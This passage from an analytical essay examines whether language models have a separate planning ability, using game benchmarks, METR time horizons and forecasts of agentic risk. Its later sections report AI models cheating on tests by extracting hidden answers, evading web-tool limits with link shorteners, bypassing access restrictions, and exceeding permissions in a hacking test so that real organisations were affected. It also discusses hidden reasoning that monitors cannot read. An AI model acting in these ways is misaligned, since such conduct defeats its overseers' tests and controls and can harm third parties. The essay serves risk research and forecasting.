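That analysis also found a second component, of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks, operating a computer and building factories in the video game Factorio, and low if they were good at vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The component may just reflect what each company trained for, since the five highest models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. That makes it weak evidence of a planning ability, even though the first group of tasks involves long sequences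 of actions. The games didn't group together, either. Balrog contributed to the general component about as much as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Factorio was prominent only in the second.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. He then split the models by period, using four benchmarks, and found that this share peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024 and fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. He suggests that a second factor had appeared, separating "depth of search" from "breadth of recall".

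This would be the kind of separate ability that lookahead might produce, but there is very little evidence for it. The last period contains only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions. The first component must therefore explain at least a third of the variance, and a few unusual results can change its share a lot. Krakauer also counts GPQA among the tests of search depth, although it wasn't one of the four benchmarks in this analysis. He acknowledges that there are too few models to confirm a second factor.

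### Where games stand against the index

Epoch AI plots EBR-bench scores against the ECI, with a line showing the expected score for each ECI value. According to Epoch AI, a model above the line plays Earthborne Rangers better than expected for its general level. That doesn't necessarily mean it plans better. Much of Astra's initial lead on EBR-bench came from one powerful card, so a model can score far above the line by finding a single trick.

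EBR-bench and Chess Puzzles also help determine the ECI. A model that does well on them gets a slightly higher ECI, which raises its expected score and shrinks its residual. The effect is small for a model with dozens of scores but could matter for one with only four, the minimum that Epoch AI accepts. Researchers could avoid this by refitting the index without any of the games and then comparing the scores on each game with the new index.

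Chess ratings from the Lichess-scale leaderboard aren't among the 59 benchmarks, so they already avoid this problem. The table compares the leaderboard's ratings from mid-November 2026 with ECI values from September. Astra's ECI is the value in Lee's comparison.

| Model | ECI | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 1430 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 1010 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1963 |
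| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 1072 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 378 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 1587 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 1996 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have almost the same ECI, but their chess ratings differ by 891 points, enough for Gemini to score about 99 points in a hundred games. Across all eight models, the correlation between ECI and chess rating is about 0.2. It rises to about 0.5 without GPT-5.5, whose rating varies widely between leaderboards. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive, but ECI clearly doesn't predict well how two models of similar general ability will compare at chess. It predicts better when the models span a longer period, since GPT-4, an older model with an ECI of 126, has a chess rating of 6.

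ARC-AGI-3 isn't part of the index either. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same ECI in September (161.1 and 161.6), but Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, this difference would correspond to nearly eight ECI points, or more than six months of progress.

Another way to classify a game is to find other benchmarks on which the same models do well. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* measured how much models' standing differed between each pair of 27 benchmarks, then grouped the most similar benchmarks using three methods. All three put Chess Puzzles with coding, command-line use and professional work. Competition mathematics was in a second group and FrontierMath in a third.

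The essay's author guesses that chess and the tasks grouped with it all require multi-step reasoning. If so, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete should probably be in the same group, but it was grouped with FrontierMath instead. As the author points out, many pairs of benchmarks had few models tested on both. The groups may therefore partly reflect which models were tested. The grouping is weak evidence that chess and agentic work share an ability, but it is a reason to compare them more carefully.

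### Why scores can rise together without transfer

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the models span several years. Suppose developers train separately for mathematics and for games, and neither kind of training helps with the other. If release date accounts for three quarters of the variation in each score, the two scores will still correlate at 0.75, about the same as the median Epoch AI found. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would disappear.

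Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed this time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variance shared across benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Release date therefore explains only part of this factor. The rest could come from a general ability, but some developers also have more money, data and computing power, which they can use to improve everything at once. The sample also includes the same models at low and high effort, and low effort probably reduces many scores together.

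Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two situations that would produce similar tables of scores. In the "deep" case, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it gets better results everywhere. In the "contingent" case, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the second explanation, partly because developers are paying for training data in so many specialised fields, but acknowledges that they might do so even if training carried over well between fields.

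The difference matters most for tasks that nobody trained for. In the deep case, a model with a high ECI should do well on them too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of the index. This is only weak evidence against the deep case, because the tasks may be harder than most of the benchmarks in the index.

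Even if two benchmarks fit the index perfectly, scores on one can lag far behind scores on the other. For example, if a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a game has a difficulty of 164, both with a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% in mathematics and 20% in the game. At the recent pace, the best model a year later would have an ECI of 164 and should score 80% in mathematics and 50% in the game. Both sets of scores match the index's predictions exactly, but the game is always a year behind. A correlation between the scores therefore doesn't imply that mathematics and the game will reach a given level at the same time.

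### What a separate planning ability would look like

If models differ in a planning ability that the general index misses, their residuals should agree across tasks that need lookahead. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a suitable statistical model, called a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every question and other factors, uncorrelated with it, each affect only one group. The paper uses one group per benchmark, but the same design would work with a group made up of chess, Sokoban and unfamiliar board games. Once the general factor is removed, each residual would be

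residual = λ × P + noise,

where P is how much better a model plans than its general level suggests, and λ is how strongly the task depends on planning. A model with a high P should do better than expected on all three games, and a model with a low P should do worse on all three. λ should also be larger for puzzles with deeper solutions than for shallow puzzles from the same game. Tests of factual knowledge should show no such pattern.

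A model that had merely practised chess would do better than expected only at chess. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) could help detect this. It has the same format as Chess Puzzles but uses a secret variant of a well-known game, so developers can't easily prepare for it. If the models that beat expectations at chess also did so at the secret variant, special training on chess would be a less likely explanation.

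The published data don't show a separate planning ability. Google's models are unusually strong at chess for their ECI, but OpenAI's models win most often at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire. Factorio and Balrog fell on different components, and Chess Puzzles grouped with coding rather than with other games. Each of these observations could have other explanations, since Slay the Spire also requires a model to read a screen and the clustering is rough.

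The data don't rule out a separate planning ability either. Few models have scores from comparable settings on several games that need lookahead, and the large factor analyses mostly leave games out. A planning ability also wouldn't show up in the residuals if developers had improved it at the same rate as models' other abilities. Researchers could then detect it only by changing one ability without the others, as in a training experiment.

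## What the evidence adds to forecasts of agentic risk

Agentic risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Such systems would presumably have to plan, so results in games seem relevant to forecasting it, but people can draw opposite conclusions from them. One argument is reassuring and has three premises:

- An AI agent can do serious harm on its own only if it can plan far ahead.
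- Games such as chess measure how well a player can plan far ahead.
- Language models are weak at those games.

If all three are true, language models can't yet do serious harm on their own, and game results should give some warning before they can. The opposite argument is alarming:

- Models have improved enormously at mathematics and coding because their general ability to reason has improved.
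- Planning depends on the same ability.
- Models' planning must therefore have improved enormously too, which brings dangerous autonomy close.

The best models now play chess like strong club players, and GPT-6 Astra solves most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median person, although it still loses most runs at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire. The alarming argument about agentic risk depends on reasoning gains being general, and the training experiments don't show that practice at mathematics improves lookahead in games. The argument's conclusion could still be true, because developers also train models directly on long tasks, which could improve planning even if practice at mathematics doesn't.

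Both arguments rely on the assumption that planning ability determines how dangerous an agent is. But an agent that plans poorly might still complete a long task by correcting its mistakes as it goes, and some harmful actions might require little planning.

### Games and the work agents do

Mistakes are easier to recover from in much of an agent's work than in chess. A chess player can't take a move back, and the opponent looks for the flaw in every move. A programming agent that breaks something usually gets an error message, and it can undo the change and try again. It can also divide a large job into parts and test each one separately.

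Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 100-step task right, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If it corrects none of its errors, it succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it corrects nine in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and it succeeds 90% of the time (0.999^100).

Dividing the work can help as much. An agent gets through ten steps without an error about 90% of the time. If it splits a 100-step task into ten equal parts, and can reliably test each part and redo it once if it fails, it completes each part 99% of the time and all ten parts 91% of the time.

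| Conditions | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The agent corrects nothing | 37% |
| It corrects nine in ten errors | 90% |
| The same, but 20 of the steps can't be undone | 75% |
| Ten parts, each with a reliable test and one retry | 91% |

None of these improvements requires the agent to look further ahead. Looking ahead matters more when the agent can't undo a step, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file.

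An experiment by METR (2026) illustrates the difference between building something and playing to win. In March, a researcher there had Claude Opus 4.6 write text-only versions of two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, with simplified rules. The model produced mostly playable games for about $20 and $6, work the researcher estimated would take a person two to eight weeks. Around that time, leading models could barely beat Slay the Spire. Unlike a programmer, who can run the code and fix it, a player who dies has to start again.

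In July, the researcher examined the Slay the Spire version more closely and found moderate problems that only careful inspection or an experienced player was likely to reveal. An agent may therefore notice and fix far fewer than nine in ten of its errors when they take a long time to surface.

Some dangerous tasks are more like chess than programming. An intruder in a computer network has an opponent if a security team is watching, and can't undo an action that has set off an alarm. Weak lookahead is therefore more reassuring when alert people stand in the way of the harm than when nobody is trying to prevent it.

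### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

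P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 1. The agent should complete an eight-hour task half the time and a two-hour task 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR wants tasks that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

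*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the latest values, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In January METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023 and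 6.5 months over the whole record.

An agent's horizon can grow without deeper lookahead, because correcting more errors also lengthens it. In the 100-step example, an agent that corrects no errors has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it corrects nine in ten errors, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

The pattern of failures, however, suggests that agents fail consistently on some tasks rather than just making occasional slips. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have failed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Something about particular tasks must have made it fail repeatedly. The cause could have been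 poor planning, missing knowledge or a tool that it couldn't use, and the horizon doesn't distinguish between these.

METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although METR's staff would not have used any of the designs. Progress is therefore visible in this kind of work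 too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends there to remain hard to establish.

### Disputes about the horizons

Most technical criticism concerns the human completion times. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) estimated that correcting a different problem, random error in the human times, might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0% to 60%. The doubling time is more secure, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, more skilled professionals may have done the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

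Progress may be uneven even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. We can't assume that the next tenfold increase will be as hard as either.

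*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to the fixed 50% standard because people also fail at long tasks. It instead measures the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This is a reasonable way to compare models with people, but an agent that beats a contractor who has never seen the project might not beat an employee who knows it well.

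Cheating also makes time horizons harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Counting them as failures makes a model that could have solved the task honestly look less capable than it is, while counting them as successes means the horizon partly measures skill at finding flaws in tests. Risk forecasters should also want to see the cheating rate, because a model that ignores the rules of a test may ignore other restrictions.

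### Results on real work

OpenAI's record of its own research provides a check on the horizons. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the share of two- to four-hour tasks the company's agents complete unaided doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. A success rate near 50% on these tasks implies a horizon of roughly two to four hours, perhaps a twentieth to a tenth of the working week that METR measured.

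In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He extrapolates METR's horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index and gets horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. By his figures, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work.

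Several differences between the tasks could explain much of this gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier discussion. METR's human testers also lack that background, so a task that takes them a week might take an insider two days. Some of the tasks inside a company may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short even if it rarely failed at feasible tasks. The internal figures are still the better guide to what agents accomplish at OpenAI today. The doubling is also considerable progress on work that includes some of the messiness missing from METR's older tasks.

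Hong reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own work and staff graded the results by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. In an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The work included graphic design and planning research projects, and models had to gather the background for themselves. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved a lot in a few weeks and OpenAI's didn't.

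The 17-point gap may not mean that Fable plans better, because Hong describes other weaknesses in the models as a group. They relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Revising a first attempt requires judging work already done, which is different from foreseeing what comes next.

The two companies rank in the opposite order on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, although it did poorly at software engineering. A forecaster would therefore need results on the kind of work that could lead to the harm in question, rather than a general index or an average over professional work.

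### How much planning does harm take?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

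These actions seem to have required little lookahead. To use a shortened link to get past a filter, a model only has to foresee that the new address will lead to the same page. The other workarounds may have taken several attempts, but a model that gets a response after each attempt can choose the next one without a long plan. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't count the steps.

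The form is a different kind of case, because a model that had looked ahead to what the recipient would do with the submission might not have sent it. Better planning could therefore reduce accidental harm while making deliberate harm easier, so a forecaster can't assume that every gain in planning increases the risk.

More serious incidents occurred during tests of hacking skill, in which developers or evaluators had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Hacking tasks can take many steps, and these runs probably involved more planning than a shortened link.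 But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These explanations concern what the model was willing to do and what its surroundings allowed, rather than its planning ability, since a model that plans well can still stay within its instructions.

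In OpenAI's tests, the more capable model was less willing to exceed its permissions. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond what they were permitted to do. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, although Astra was far better at ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster who looked only at ability would have expected more unauthorised actions from Astra. However, OpenAI designed the test after a known incident, and Astra's good behaviour there may not extend to situations that nobody has thought to test.

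None of this shows that a catastrophe would take little planning. Keeping up an attack for weeks against people who are trying to stop it would probably require anticipating their responses. But an attacker can sometimes make up for weak planning by trying many times. If a plan has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The attempts stop being independent once defenders learn from early failures, so an attacker's weak planning provides more protection where people detect failed attempts quickly.

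### What forecasters use

Forecasters used to rely heavily on time horizons. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group forecasts when AI will automate coding and AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. In April 2026 its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

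By August the group had become more critical. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree about whether the growth should speed up as computing power increases, and the answer can change the forecast a great deal. The group therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and came to prefer the second.

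In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They estimate that AI alone speeds up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

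Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

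The November update combines extrapolations of research taste (skill at choosing worthwhile experiments), the speed-up that staff report, the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and the speed-up associated with each extra point on Epoch AI's index. The simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. None of these methods treats planning as a separate quantity. Research taste probably includes some planning, since choosing an experiment means predicting what its result would let you do next, but it also includes knowledge and judgement.

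A forecast of how much AI will speed up research can defensibly leave out planning. If AI is already speeding up research, a forecaster can extrapolate the speed-up without knowing how the models achieve it. Leaving out planning is riskier in a forecast of harm, because a company can record its research output every month but has few serious incidents to extrapolate from. Planning would be worth including separately if weak planning limited harmful actions more than it limits research.

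Forecasts based on time horizons can go out of date quickly, as Cotra's did. On 14 January she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. In November METR measured a horizon of a working week, which is at about the top of her range, although the set of tasks had changed in between.

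### Measurements that would help

A forecaster who used chess to measure dangerous autonomy in 2026 would have missed most of the growth in time horizons. The top chess rating for unaided play has hardly moved since February, while the longest time horizon has grown from about 12 hours to about a working week. Treating that longer horizon as a measure of lookahead, however, could have led a forecaster to overestimate how much lookahead had improved.

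Researchers could separate foresight from correction by giving models two versions of the same task, one where the model can undo its actions and one where every action is final. A model that completed 90% of the tasks when it could undo mistakes and 40% when it couldn't would be relying heavily on correction, and better monitoring or approval before irreversible steps should limit what it can do. If a later model scored 90% and 85%, foresight or greater accuracy would have replaced much of that correction. Varying how many steps pass before a mistake has consequences would help distinguish foresight from accuracy, since only foresight should matter more as the delay grows.

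It would also help to know how much a model can work out without writing anything down, because monitors can't read that part of its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the time horizon with written reasoning switched off. Its estimate for Astra is in line with the 30 minutes the UK AI Security Institute found using mathematics alone. The same forecasters had expected such horizons to exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of references. Performance on these tasks is closer to a measure of hidden lookahead than an ordinary time horizon is. But Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so those 10 can no longer show how much better it is than earlier models.

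To forecast harm itself, forecasters need to know how often models take unauthorised actions when they have the opportunity. The measured rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to real systems, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. That is one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to gain such access. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access found three cases, or one in 47,000. In the UK institute's test, where the model certainly had access, the rate was about one in five.

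Those rates come from different models and tests, so they don't form a trend. To produce a useful series, evaluators would need to give each new model the same access and the same kinds of obstacle, and record how often it stops, asks for permission or finds a way around. They would have to keep some of the obstacles secret so that developers couldn't train for them. The size of a change would still be hard to interpret. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A rate of unauthorised actions avoids part of that problem because it counts events, although a shortened link and a breach of a real company's systems should not count equally.
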